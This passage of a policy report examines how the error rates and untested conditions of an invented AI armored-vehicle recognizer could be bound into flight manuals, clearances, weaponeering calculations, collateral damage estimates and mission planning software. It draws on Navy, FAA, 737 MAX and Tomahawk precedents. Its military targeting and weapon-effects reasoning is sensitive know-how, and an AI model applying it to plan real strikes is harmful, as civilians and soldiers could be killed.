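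These labels do not fit targeting mistakes exactly. The general standard defines a warning by the risk to "personnel", which a writer could take to mean only the force's own people. The writer might then print a caution about mission effectiveness, rather than a warning, where a mistaken attack could kill a truck driver. Navy flight manuals avoid this problem by referring simply to injury or death. In these manuals, "shall" is mandatory, "should" is a recommendation and "may" is optional, so "Operators should identify targets by other means" is only advice, even in bold type under the heading "Warning".

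### System manuals and tactics manuals

A system manual covers what the equipment can do and how to operate it, while a tactics manual covers how to fight with it. A Navy aircraft has two main system documents. The NATOPS (Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization) manual contains the procedures, limitations and training requirements for operating the aircraft. The Naval Aviation Technical Information Product (NATIP) contains technical data and limitations for its weapons, sensors and mission systems. According to NAVAIR (2016), the two make up the aircraft's permanent flight clearance, the formal approval to fly within stated limits. The limits of a recognizer on a Navy drone would fit best in the NATIP, and the tactics manuals would build on them.

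The table shows how the Navy's publications might divide up the invented recognizer. The speeds are typical, not official.

| Publication | What it would cover | Who approves a change | How fast it can change | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATOPS manual | How to operate the drone and its displays | Naval aviation's senior command; NAVAIR for technical changes | Months for routine changes, days for urgent ones | Limitations bind |
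| NATIP | Tested conditions, error rates, limitations | NAVAIR's airworthiness office | Months for routine changes, days for urgent ones | Limitations bind |
| Interim flight clearance | Temporary limits for a new version | NAVAIR's airworthiness office | Days to weeks | Binds until it expires |
| Tactics manual | How to search for armor at night with a second drone | The Navy's warfare development centers | Months to years, with faster bulletins | Mostly advice |
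| Unit procedures | Which operator checks the image | The unit's commander | Hours to days | Binds the unit |

The Navy makes it easier to change a procedure than a limit. While a NATOPS manual is still preliminary, the officer who manages it can change procedures through a shortened process, but NAVAIR must review technical changes. The same rule would suit a recognizer's manual. A squadron that found a better way to confirm the recognizer's declarations could get it into the manual quickly, but it couldn't extend the permitted range until somebody had checked the test data.

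The drawback is that the error rate and the response to it can end up in different books. An operator might read in the NATIP that the recognizer wrongly declares 9% of trucks at night, but find the advice to use a second sensor only in the tactics manual. If testers measure new rates for version 2.2, the NATIP may also change months before the tactics manual does. Each tactic should therefore list the software version it was written for, so that a reader can at least tell when it is out of date.

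### Which recognizer limits suit a manual

The best reason to put a limit in a manual is that crews train on the manual. Naval aviators regularly take open-book and closed-book examinations on NATOPS and an evaluation flight. A limit in the manual can become an exam question, so new crew members will learn it even after others have forgotten the message that announced it. This works well for limits that are few, stable and easy to see, such as a maximum range, a minimum camera angle or a rule against use in snow.

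A large table of error rates works badly in a manual. Suppose testers wanted separate rates for two kinds of light, four of weather, four of terrain and three range bands. That makes 96 combinations, and testing each with 100 trucks would take 9,600 trucks. No operator could memorize 96 rates. The manual could instead give an envelope, a single set of conditions within which the false declaration rate stays below a stated figure, and planners could keep the full table. The envelope loses information, since a crew working at noon over open ground gets the same figure as one working at the edge of the permitted conditions.

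Keeping the recognizer's limits secret is a problem mainly for crewed aircraft. Army pilots must have the manual accessible in the aircraft on every flight, so an enemy who captured the aircraft might also learn the recognizer's weaknesses. For drones, *MIL-PRF-63029J* requires only that the manual be accessible to the operator, who may be hundreds of miles from the fighting. A classified supplement would be practical for an operator at that distance, but less so for a soldier flying a small drone from a trench.

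Slow revision is harder to solve. If developers retrain the recognizer every week and a routine change to the manual takes three months, the printed error rates will always be for an old version. The manual should therefore contain only the rules that stay the same between versions, such as checking the image before every attack and using only versions listed in the current clearance. The error rates can go on a dated card like the one in the second section. A manual can list conditions that a crew can't observe, such as a new type of camouflage, but the crew can't learn from it when those conditions apply.

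### How a tested speed becomes a legal duty

In civil aviation, one set of rules covers every step from the flight test to the pilot. Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers airliners, has sections on operating limitations, on markings and placards, and on the flight manual. An airliner's maximum operating speed goes through them like this:

1. Test pilots dive the airplane to a speed that no airline should ever reach and check that they can still control it.
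2. The manufacturer sets a maximum operating speed far enough below this dive speed that pilots are highly unlikely to reach the dive speed by accident. Section 25.1501 requires manufacturers to establish such limits and make them available to the crew.
3. The manufacturer writes the speed into the flight manual. Under section 25.1583, *Operating limitations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the manual must state that pilots may not deliberately exceed it in climb, cruise or descent, unless they have authorization to do so for flight tests or training.
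4. The FAA approves the entry. Section 25.1581, which the 2014 Code of Federal Regulations prints just before *Operating limitations*, requires the manufacturer to keep approved parts of the manual clearly separate from unapproved ones.
5. The pilot must obey it. Section 91.9, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*, forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft without complying with the limitations in its approved manual, markings and placards.

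Targeting models lack the last step, making the limits binding. Section 91.9 does this for every approved limitation at once, so nobody has to copy the speed into an order before each flight. A pilot who ignores a limitation can lose their license. The rule about separating approved text would also help with recognizers, because it would keep a developer's expectations about snow apart from the figures testers have measured.

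Aircraft limits can also cover weather and other conditions. Two sections of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) require manufacturers to establish the kinds of operation an airliner is limited to and the extremes of temperature and altitude in which it may fly. An airplane not approved for icing conditions may not fly into known ice, even if nobody has shown that it would crash. The snow rule for the recognizer is similar, since a lack of evidence is enough to prohibit the use.

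The rule for crosswinds is different. Manufacturers must demonstrate that an airliner can land safely in a crosswind of a certain strength. If the test pilots did not find that wind limiting, the manual usually lists it as a "demonstrated" value, and a pilot may legally land in a stronger one. The rules may differ partly because a pilot who feels a crosswind landing going wrong can climb away and try again, whereas ice can build up until the pilot can no longer escape it. A recognizer gives its operator even less warning than ice does, so the icing rule is the better model for a limit on using the recognizer in snow.

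### Flight clearances and airworthiness releases

The armed services, not the FAA, certify their own aircraft operations, through offices with considerable independence. A Department of Defense directive requires each service's airworthiness authority to establish a technical authority that can independently assess aircraft and set their limits. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025) also requires the airworthiness office to be sufficiently independent of the acquisition program and the aircraft's operators. The Army's materiel release process, by contrast, relied heavily on the program manager.

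The U.S. Army calls its approval to fly an aircraft an airworthiness release. Under the Army's *Airworthiness Qualification of Aircraft Systems* (2007), since replaced by a 2016 edition, soldiers could not fly an aircraft or operate a drone without a release or an equivalent approval. The limits in a release came from analysis, tests and operating experience, and they covered weather as well as speed and weight. Commanders had to keep a copy of every applicable release in the aircraft's logbook, including when the aircraft went to another unit, so the new commander also received the limits.

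A Navy flight clearance is valid only for the configurations, flight envelopes and operations it specifies. If several clearances apply to one aircraft, the crew must observe the most restrictive limits. Any change to the specified configuration or operation requires a new or revised clearance. This requirement is much clearer than Directive 3000.09's rule on new reviews.

NAVAIR can also restrict a clearance temporarily, usually by naval message. The message should contain the restriction, the reason for it and the conditions for lifting it. An officer required to fill in those three parts could hardly have sent the Patriot batteries only a vague warning about "very long run times," as happened in February 1991.

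However, these approvals have the same gap as Britain's Release to Service, because they mainly concern safe flight. NAVAIR's manual specifically excludes any guarantee that a modification "will perform its intended function". The NATIP can include limits on mission systems, but an engineer assessing safety of flight has no particular reason to supply a false declaration rate.

It is also uncertain whether retraining would require a new clearance. Changes to user data files generally do not, if they don't affect flight, propulsion or weapons control and a responsible engineer certifies this in writing. A retrained recognizer may be just a new data file. NAVAIR can also issue a "green box" clearance, mostly for flight tests, which lets a program change software versions freely when the software cannot affect airworthiness. But another rule requires NAVAIR to evaluate changes to critical displayed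 information that may affect weapon release or employment, and a "tank" label shown to the operator seems to be such information. This rule should take precedence over the data file exemption, though a program office in a hurry could argue for the exemption.

### What the 737 MAX manual left out

Even a binding manual cannot protect a crew from something its writers left out. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked FAA staff to let the company leave MCAS out of the crew's operating manual and training because, he said, it worked only far outside normal flight, and they agreed. Around the same time, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more power over the tail. The FAA staff responsible for pilot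 training did not learn of the extension until after the first crash.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. All 189 people on board died. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. An alert meant to show when the airplane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, so the pilots couldn't easily observe the fault either.

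The rules on flight manuals did not prevent the omission. Section 25.1581 requires a manual to include information "necessary for safe operation because of design, operating, or handling characteristics", which seems to cover MCAS. But someone has to judge what is necessary, and the officials who did so had an outdated description of the software. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year.

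Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add an entry to the limitations chapter of the flight manual. The entry required crews to follow an existing emergency procedure if the tail moved without a command and certain other signs were present. The order didn't name MCAS. In March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people. Its crew cut the electric power to the tail's trim system, as the procedure required, but then couldn't move the tail by hand at high speed. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

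The second crash shows that a binding entry does not by itself solve the problem. The limitation was in force and the crew followed at least part of it, but the required action was too hard to carry out in the conditions they faced. Regulators grounded the airplane, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they indicated that the nose was too high.

A recognizer's role could change in the same way. Its developers might truthfully tell the manual's writers that it only draws an operator's attention to vehicles, and the writers might see no need for a limitation. If a later update let the recognizer pass its declarations straight to a weapon, the old entry would be dangerously incomplete. The office that approves the manual should therefore hear about changes in what the recognizer does as well as in its error rates.

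### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

A pilot can read a speed limit off an instrument. For helicopters, *Operating limitations* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to provide the information for marking airspeed and rotor limits on or near their indicators. Airliners also sound an alarm when they slightly exceed their maximum speed. The operator of a target recognizer can see snow, but has no instrument that shows how far an image is from the training data.

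Developers can approximate such a dial with software that estimates how unusual an image is, but the software would have its own error rates. Suppose that it flags 90% of images with snow and 5% of images without, and that 20 of every 1,000 images contain snow. It would then correctly flag 18 images, miss two with snow and wrongly flag 49. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false, and operators would soon learn to ignore them. Testers also could not know how well it detected surprises that they had not thought of. The software could still be useful as an extra alarm, but a limitation that depended on it would be much weaker than a speed limit.

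Another difference is that engineers can often infer how an airplane will behave between two tested speeds because they understand the physics, whereas a recognizer's good results at noon and midnight do not guarantee good results at dawn. Around sunrise and sunset, a vehicle and the ground behind it can reach similar temperatures, and an infrared camera may barely distinguish them. If the testers of the invented recognizer tested it only at noon and midnight, the card's "sunrise to sunset" would cover hours that nobody had tested. Testers therefore need to test a recognizer throughout its envelope, not just near the edges.

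Pilots also have a personal reason to respect a speed limit, because they're in the airplane. A drone operator who relies on the recognizer in snow may be putting only other people at risk. Discipline and records have to make up for some of that difference. For example, the software could log every declaration an operator accepts, along with the image.

Finally, combat commanders sometimes need to break a limit. US rules let civil pilots deviate from limits as far as an emergency requires, and the armed forces have broader exceptions. The Department of the Air Force lets commanders fly missions without an airworthiness approval when there is no time to get one, if they take prudent steps to reduce the risk. Once engineers have documented and mitigated the risks, NAVAIR can clear some aircraft despite open questions about their airworthiness, and the decision to fly then becomes an operational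 one. The US Army rules of 2007 included a narrower exception for flying foreign aircraft that might not meet American standards. Headquarters granted the first waiver, and only an officer ranked colonel or above could extend it to further flights. Each extension had to be limited, for example to one event or place, and justified in writing.

The Army's exception is the best one to copy for a recognizer. A general permission to accept risk would let a busy headquarters ignore the snow limit all winter, while a ban without exceptions might stop a unit from using its only means of finding tanks that were about to overrun it. A waiver for one mission at a time would allow use in such an emergency and leave a record of who made the decision.

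### One limit, written twice

As a warning, the snow limit might read:

> **WARNING**  
> Testers have not measured how well version 2.1 of the armored-vehicle recognizer works in snow. It may classify civilian or friendly vehicles as targets, and an attack on them could cause death or injury. In snow, operators should identify targets by other means.

As a binding limitation, it might read:

> **LIMITATION**  
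> When snow is falling or is on the ground in the camera's view, operators shall not attack based on a declaration by version 2.1 of the armored-vehicle recognizer. They shall identify the target by other means.  
> A commander ranked colonel or above may waive this limitation for one mission at a time. The commander shall record the reason and the precautions taken, and send a copy to the program office within 24 hours.

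Both versions use the same evidence, but they would have different effects.

| Situation | With the warning | With the limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The recognizer declares a tank in snow, and the operator can't identify it in the image | The operator may accept the declaration after considering the risk | The operator must find other evidence or hold fire |
| The operator can clearly see that it is an enemy tank | The operator may attack if the rules of engagement allow it | The same, because the identification no longer depends on the recognizer |
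| A commander wants to rely on declarations in snow | The commander needs nobody's permission and need not record the decision | A colonel must waive the limit for that mission |
| The unit attacks a bus | Investigators ask whether the operator's judgment was reasonable | Investigators ask whether the operator broke the limit or a colonel waived it |
| A new crew trains | Instructors discuss the risk | Instructors can test the crew on a fixed rule |

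The warning is faster to use and gives more weight to what the operator can see, which helps if the operator has information that the manual's writers lacked. In this case the operator has very little such information, because the recognizer's score may be just as high for a snow-covered bus as for a tank. The limitation is better here, and it is less restrictive than it might seem, since it bans only attacks that rely on the recognizer's declaration.

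A limitation would not suit every gap in the tests. A warning would have been right for Patriot's missing data on cruise missiles in 2010, because crews still needed to fire. The night rule for the recognizer is less clear-cut. Requiring a second sensor could reasonably be a limitation, but operators then could not rely on the recognizer at night whenever that sensor broke down, so units would probably need waivers more often.

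Frequent waivers would weaken the limitation. If a colonel signed one every snowy morning, operators would come to treat the limitation as a warning rather than a ban. The program office would at least see the pattern from its copies of the waivers. Ten in a month would be a strong reason to test the recognizer in snow, and the results might justify replacing the ban with a measured error rate.

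## Using recognizer error rates when choosing a weapon for a target

A limitation in a manual helps a crew that already has the recognizer, but planners must first decide whether to attack a tank with the drone that carries it or with another weapon. They decide partly by calculating how likely each weapon is to damage the target. That calculation could easily include the recognizer's detection rate, but it has no term for the false declaration rate.

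### Where weaponeers come in

US forces plan attacks through the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on targets.
2. Analysts develop and prioritize targets, which includes establishing what each one is.
3. In capabilities analysis, weaponeers estimate what the available weapons would do to each target.
4. The commander decides what to attack and assigns forces.
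5. Units plan and carry out their missions.
6. Analysts assess the results.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's student guide for the Joint Targeting School and a presentation from INCOSE, a systems engineering society, both put capabilities analysis third in the targeting cycle. A weaponeer therefore usually starts with a target that somebody else has identified. The U.S. Air Force's older *USAF Intel Targeting Guide* also covers target validation in one chapter and weaponeering in the next. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a separate 230-page Joint Chiefs instruction on identifying targets correctly. After so much checking, a weaponeer can reasonably treat the label "tank" as a fact.

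That is less safe when a target appears during an operation. Staff then use a faster process called dynamic targeting, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They choose the weapon in the "target" step, possibly only minutes after a recognizer has helped with the "find" step.

### What the munitions manuals contain

The standard US source for weaponeering is the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals (JMEMs), which began as printed books and are now mainly software. The services pool their test data in the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, which maintains the manuals. DOT&E, the testing office that Hegseth cut in 2025, has long overseen the group.

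A weaponeer enters the type of target and the kind of damage wanted, since it takes less damage to stop a tank from moving than to destroy it. The other inputs include the weapon and its fuze, the height, range and angle of the attack, and the accuracy of the weapon and the target's coordinates. The output is the probability that one weapon will do the wanted damage, or the number of weapons needed to reach a chosen probability.

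Suppose a weapon hits its target 80% of the time and 70% of hits do the required damage. One weapon then succeeds with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If shots are independent, two weapons succeed with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.56)² ≈ 0.81, so a commander who wants at least an 80% chance needs two.

A weaponeer already has to choose a target type and a fuze to look up a bomb's effect, so a recognizer's error rates could be listed by light and weather in the same way. The entry would also need to specify the range, viewing angle and software version.

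### Adding the recognizer to the calculation

Suppose that the drone with the invented recognizer carries its own warhead, and a planner launches it to look for a tank. The calculation from launch to effect then has three terms:

P(tank damaged) = P(found and recognized) × P(hit, if recognized) × P(damaged, if hit)

The test results give the first term if the tank comes into the camera's view. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the chance that the enemy shoots the drone down. It also leaves out the operator's image check, which would catch some mistakes and perhaps reject a few real tanks.

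Day: 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.53

Night: 0.90 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

In snow, the recognition term is unknown, so the result could be anything from zero to 0.56. A planner who leaves recognition out of the calculation in effect sets it to 1. The drone then appears to have a 56% chance of success in snow, which is better than its tested performance on a clear day.

A planner could reasonably ignore the drop in success from 53% by day to 50% at night. Even if the hit and damage figures were exact, the test intervals for recognition would give overlapping success ranges of 52 to 54% by day and 46 to 53% at night. But the false declaration rate rises from 2 to 9% at night. If the warhead is as likely to hit and damage a truck as a tank, the chance of damaging each truck that comes into view rises from 1.1 to 5.0%. The real figures would probably be higher, because trucks are easier to damage.

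A planner who tries to make up for the lower effectiveness can increase the danger to trucks. The table adds two options for a night attack. In one, a second drone attacks whatever the first has declared a target. In the other, a soldier who can see the target guides a missile to it. The figures for the soldier are also invented: 85% of tanks recognized, 1% of trucks mistaken for tanks, and a 75% chance of a hit.

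| Option | Chance of damaging a tank in view | Chance of damaging each truck in view |
|---|---|---|
| One drone by day | 53% | 1.1% |
| One drone at night | 50% | 5.0% |
| Two drones at night | 73% | 7.3% |
| Guided missile at night | 45% | 0.5% |

The last column shows that choosing the missile over a single drone lowers effectiveness by about five percentage points but reduces the danger to each truck by about 90%. A planner who saw only the middle column would send two drones and rank the missile last. A commander might still prefer the drones if tanks were about to overrun a position, but should know about the danger to the trucks when deciding.

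Extra weapons also cannot make up for a tank that the recognizer misses, so the chance of success at night stays below 90% however many drones follow the first one's declaration. A planner who put the 50% figure straight into the formula for repeated shots would calculate a 94% chance of success for four drones, but the correct figure is 87%.

The calculation changes if the recognizer runs before anyone chooses the weapon. For example, a surveillance drone might identify a vehicle as a tank, and headquarters might then send an aircraft to bomb it. The weaponeer then needs the probability that the vehicle is a tank, which depends on both the recognizer and how many trucks are in the area. Multiplying by the 90% detection rate would be a mistake, because the recognizer has already identified the vehicle as a tank.

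### Whether existing tools cover recognition

Models of target recognition are much older than learned recognizers, but most of them describe human observers. In 1958 John Johnson, a researcher at a US Army laboratory in Virginia, measured how much detail observers needed in an image. For a 50% chance of detecting a target, they needed to resolve about one pair of lines across its narrowest dimension. Recognizing its type took about four pairs, and identifying it more exactly took just over six. The Army later developed models that use the sensor, the target's contrast and the atmosphere to predict how far away an observer can recognize a vehicle.

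A planner could use such a prediction as the first term in the calculation, but it would be a poor substitute for testing a learned recognizer. The models assume that recognition depends mainly on how much detail the observer can resolve, but a learned recognizer may fail on a sharp image of a tank in snow. The models also mainly predict how often observers recognize real targets, and provide little information about how often observers mistake a tractor for a target.

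A separate model or the analyst who nominated the target usually does the recognition, outside the weapon-effects calculation. The current munitions software is not public, and there is no public evidence that it accepts a learned recognizer's error rates as an input.

### Collateral damage estimation

Planners consider bystanders mainly through collateral damage estimation, in which analysts estimate how much an attack could harm civilians and civilian property near the target. The US method has five levels. Analysts first look for homes, schools and other protected buildings in a wide area around the target. If they find any, they repeat the check for a particular weapon, fuze and direction of attack, which usually lets them use a smaller area. If protected buildings still lie inside that area, they estimate casualties, and a more senior commander may have to approve the attack.

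Slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, ISMLLW (2018), show the distance shrinking from 500 meters at the first level to 20 at the fourth. In their example, planners wanted to attack a headquarters in Tripoli with a Mk-82 bomb. The estimate reads "D:250, N:12", apparently meaning 250 casualties by day and 12 at night, and according to the slide, an attack was allowed only at night.

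That restriction makes sense for a building, because a headquarters is still a headquarters after sunset. For vehicles that the invented recognizer has to find, the same restriction would move attacks to the hours when the recognizer is 4.5 times as likely to mistake a truck for a tank. Fewer people would be near the target, but the target would be more likely to be the wrong vehicle, and the estimate would include only the first effect.

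Under the method, analysts are supposed to have positive identification, the required certainty about what the target is, before they estimate the damage around it. They do not then calculate the probability that the identification is wrong. If the recognizer mistakes a bus full of civilians on an empty road for a tank, and there is no building within 500 meters, the attack will get the lowest collateral damage level.

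People also make this mistake without a recognizer. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military believed the car it was following carried explosives for an attack on the airport, but the driver worked for an aid organization. The missile hit the intended car, so a more accurate weapon or a better estimate of its blast would not have corrected the error.

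One remedy would be to add a line to the estimate for any target that a recognizer has declared. For the drone at night, it could read: "This recognizer wrongly declares about 9% of trucks at night, and possibly as many as 16%. It has not been tested on buses." Analysts could then consider who would be inside the vehicle if the label were wrong. This proposal would work better for planned attacks than for those that staff must approve within minutes.

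### The 2026 revision of targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reported the change in June after seeing internal documents. Under the existing procedures, a human operator initiates every action, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a news account of Bloomberg's report. The revision envisages systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises. A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision took several years of work and drew on lessons from military operations. A defense official said the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

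Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, interprets the change more dramatically, as moving people from initiating strikes to monitoring them, sometimes with only seconds to veto. That may be right, but the passage quoted in support, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", does not establish it, because the action could be a strike or a weaponeering calculation that a person reviews an hour later. The use of software in targeting is not new, since the latest public edition, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), already had an appendix on targeting automation.

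Suppose software starts a capabilities analysis whenever a recognizer declares a tank. An analyst who passed the declaration on by hand might have noticed snow in the image, but the software will pass on only what it was programmed to. If that is a label and a set of coordinates, the weaponeer will not learn about the snow. The declaration therefore needs to include the light, the weather and the software version, so that the weaponeer can check them against the recognizer's validity limits.

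Wondrasek also reports that the revised doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The warning is sensible, but staff can't judge how much reliance is too much without error rates for the conditions they are working in.

The Air Force's targeting doctrine, reissued on 1 May 2026, may reflect some of the revision. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists 50 revised definitions, changes to dynamic targeting and new requirements for reducing civilian harm. It attributes some of the changes to updates in the joint doctrine, presumably those approved in April. Its summary of the targeting changes does not mention AI, although its summary on countering weapons of mass destruction does.

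### Whether the munitions data should carry the limit

The munitions data have an advantage over a manual because planners consult them before the commander has assigned a weapon. Replacing the drone with a guided missile may take only a few minutes at that stage, but once the drone is in the air, its operator may have no choice except to hold fire. The group that maintains the data also has experience combining test results from different services, and it is separate from the program office trying to deliver the recognizer.

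However, weaponeers use the data mostly to produce a single probability for each weapon, which hides the recognizer's most dangerous weakness. Even a more precise figure for tanks would contain no information about trucks. The database would have to return separate rates for tanks and trucks, with the number of trials behind each, and a headquarters would have to keep both rates when it summarized the results on a slide for the commander.

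If testers have not measured the recognizer's error rate in snow, the software should return "no data" and leave the probability blank. Otherwise, a planner who needs a number for snow may use the one for night. The software should also return "no data" for version 2.2 of the recognizer until testers have measured its error rates, although frequent retraining could leave many blanks.

A planner who saw a blank would probably choose another weapon if one were available. But if the drone were the only weapon in range, the planner could still send it, so the rule against relying on declarations in snow also has to be in a document that binds the unit.

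## Checking limits in mission planning software

If the munitions data have no figure for snow, mission planning software could refuse to complete a plan that relies on the recognizer in snow, or at least require the planner to give a reason for relying on it. The software already rejects plans that break some physical limits. Planners have also had to consider the limits of image recognition before. In the 1991 Gulf War, those planning Tomahawk missile strikes had to forecast whether the view from the missile's camera would match its stored pictures in the light and season of the attack.

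### What the software already rejects

US Navy and Marine Corps aircrews use the Joint Mission Planning System (JMPS). It supported more than 40 types of aircraft and other forces, according to the U.S. Navy's budget document *Mission Planning* (2018). A crew plans its route, weapons and sensors, then loads the data into the aircraft and its weapons. A weapon's data load can include terrain heights, images, targeting data and geographic zones, according to the patent application *Interface Bridge For Initializing A Weapon With Mission Planning Data* (USPTO.report).

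For the F/A-18 and its electronic warfare version, one module searches for combinations of weapon and delivery conditions that would do the desired damage. It eliminates any that would take the aircraft outside its safe flight envelope, so the crew doesn't have to remember that limit.

Another limit is the launch acceptability region, the set of positions and speeds from which a weapon can reach its target. SAE International's *Common Launch Acceptability Region Approach Interface Control Document (CLARA ICD)* (2012) describes a method in which engineers simulate the weapon's flight, find the region's boundary and supply it as coefficients from which other software can redraw it. SAE International's *Common Launch Acceptability Region (CLAR) Truth Data Generator Interface Control Document (ICD)* (2005) requires a weapon model that predicts performance to an accuracy set in advance. Air Force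 slides published by IQPC, a conference organizer, show planning systems and aircraft sharing these algorithms and file formats.

Engineers already have a way to pass a weapon's limits to the people planning its use. A recognizer's limits could reach planners in a similar way, but as a table rather than a few coefficients, because its error rates may not change smoothly between tested conditions.

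Planning software can also have faults of its own. In 2010 DOT&E reported that one version miscalculated the fuel a hovering aircraft would burn. In another, planners could not copy the mission data for a glide bomb onto removable media to take to the aircraft. In 2012 DOT&E reported that Air Force testers had left a test unfinished because of faults, including some in navigation and mission loading. The Air Force had fixed the critical faults by 2013, but DOT&E found that the software still could not print correct flight plans for routes north of 60 degrees latitude. Anyone relying on such software to enforce a snow limit should test it in the Arctic first.

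### How Tomahawk planners forecast a match

The Tomahawk cruise missile navigated partly by comparing the ground below it with stored images. Irani and Christ helped develop this method at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and described it in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (1994).

An analyst chose a scene from a reconnaissance photograph. Software lowered its resolution, removed differences in average brightness and turned every pixel black or white. In flight, the missile processed its camera's pictures in the same way, slid each one over the stored scene and counted the matching pixels at every position. A wrong position matches about half the pixels by chance, so the right one has to match clearly more than half.

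The photograph could be months old by the time the missile flew, so the analyst looked for features whose appearance would change. Shadows move during the day and disappear at night or under high cloud, and trees lose their leaves. The analyst measured how much of the scene each kind of change affected and entered the result into a model that estimated the probability of the missile finding its correct position. The analyst then adjusted the map's conditions of use to be as broad as possible while keeping the reliability acceptable.

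Analysts compared the map with a newer photograph at planned intervals and replaced the map if too much had changed. In one comparison for a city with many trees, Irani and Christ concluded that a map made from summer images was unlikely to match reliably in winter.

The missile had a check of its own. The older version compared positions from three consecutive pictures and accepted a result only if at least two agreed with its measured motion. If each picture independently gives the right position with probability p, the chance of at least two right answers is:

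P(update) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

This is 97% when p is 0.9 but only 65% when p is 0.6. The real chances would be somewhat lower, because bare trees affect all three pictures at once.

These forecasts restricted missions considerably. According to GAO's *Cruise Missiles* (1995), the images had to suit the season and either day or night. Planning took 24 to 80 hours when the data were ready, and missing images delayed some missions during the war. The missile also navigated by matching the shape of the terrain, which was difficult over flat desert and left planners with few routes. Navy officials told GAO that these limitations may have contributed to the loss of some missiles. Satellite navigation later solved much of the problem because the improved missile needed only one matching scene near the target to be fully accurate.

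The forecasts had errors. For one scene, the model predicted that geometric errors would reduce matching by an average of 2%, but test flights showed an 8% loss. Overestimating the effect of system noise seemed to offset this underestimate. Errors that cancel out in tests may not do so elsewhere, so a forecast also needs validated conditions.

Tomahawk planners had two advantages that planners using a recognizer would lack. Their scenes stayed in one place, so the planners could check them against newer photographs. A poor match also usually did limited harm. Froggett (1992), a retired naval officer who had helped manage the cruise missile program, explained that the missile then got no navigation update and might lose some accuracy. A recognizer has to identify vehicles that may never have been photographed, and it still outputs a label when conditions are bad. Its planners can't predict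 each match, but they can check whether testers covered the mission's conditions.

### Weather rules in green, amber and red

The US Army was checking plans against tables of weather limits in the 1990s. *The Integrated Weather Effects Decision Aid* (Sauter, Torres and colleagues, 1999) describes software that compared forecasts with rules for 70 weapon systems, 16 of them enemy systems. The software rated each system green, amber or red over the next 24 hours. For example, it rated the Chaparral air defense missile amber in freezing rain heavier than "light". It also mapped the effects on a grid of 10-kilometer squares, and a user could click on the map to see which weather caused the problem and where the rule came from.

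The Army began collecting the rules in 1992 from weather officers, intelligence officers and weapon experts. A 1997 review removed systems no longer in service and changed or deleted many rules. A weather officer also had to confirm that the inputs were valid before anyone else used them. A recognizer's table would need the same two checks, one of the limits and one of the day's data.

However, the colors can hide a rise in errors or a lack of data. The U.S. Army's *MyWIDA helps solve complexities of battlespace weather*, which describes a later version, defines green as a loss of effectiveness below 25%, amber as 25 to 75%, and red as more than 75%. Night would be green if this scheme were applied to the invented recognizer's detection rate, which falls only from 95 to 90%. The false declaration rate, which rises from 2 to 9%, would not affect the color. Snow would have no color, because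 nobody has measured the loss. If the software showed green whenever no rule applied, snow would be green too.

Shirkey (2009), in *Risk Levels for Rule-Based Weather Decision Aids*, objected to the abrupt boundaries. Under a sample rule, the rating for sensors turns amber when visibility falls below 5 kilometers, although a sensor works about as well at 4.9 as at 5.1. Shirkey proposed smooth curves instead, using software that predicts how far away a chosen sensor can detect a target in given weather. Such curves would improve a warning about haze, but there are no measurements of the recognizer in snow to fit a curve to.

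### Newer command software

Public accounts of newer command software contain little about such checks. A short CSIS policy paper from 2026 describes two systems. Ukraine's Delta keeps drones from interfering with one another, helps identify friendly forces and streams video with AI analysis. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System became a formal program in March 2026, but its developers built it to provide a shared intelligence picture rather than to plan missions. The paper doesn't mention either system comparing a plan with the conditions in which testers measured a recognizer's performance. Because the paper is short, this is weak evidence that the checks are missing.

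The same paper recommends systematic evaluation so that forces learn where their AI fails. Limit tables would need that information. The Navy planned in 2018 to retire JMPS in 2027 and develop a replacement, which may offer an opportunity to add the tables.

### A limit table for the invented recognizer

A crew's card has room for only a few conditions, but software could search all 96 combinations of light, weather, terrain and range. A shorter table is enough to show the method. The tested ranges and maximum ages of the weather data below are also invented.

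| Data to compare | What the tests covered | Where the plan's value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer version | 2.1 | The drone itself, when the crew loads the mission |
| Date | Until 30 June 2027 | Planned launch and end of flight |
| Sun's elevation | Day rates above 0°, night rates below | Calculated from place and time |
| Snow on the ground | None | An observation less than 12 hours old |
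| Falling snow | None | A forecast less than 6 hours old |
| Range to vehicles | 500 to 2,000 meters by day, 500 to 1,000 at night | Planned height and camera settings |
| Target list | Armored vehicles | The mission order |
| Other vehicles nearby | Trucks | Intelligence reports |

The software should return one of three results:

- **In limits.** Testers covered every condition in the plan. At night the planner would see: "Expect about 9 of every 100 trucks to be wrongly declared, possibly 16. Confirm every declaration with a second sensor."
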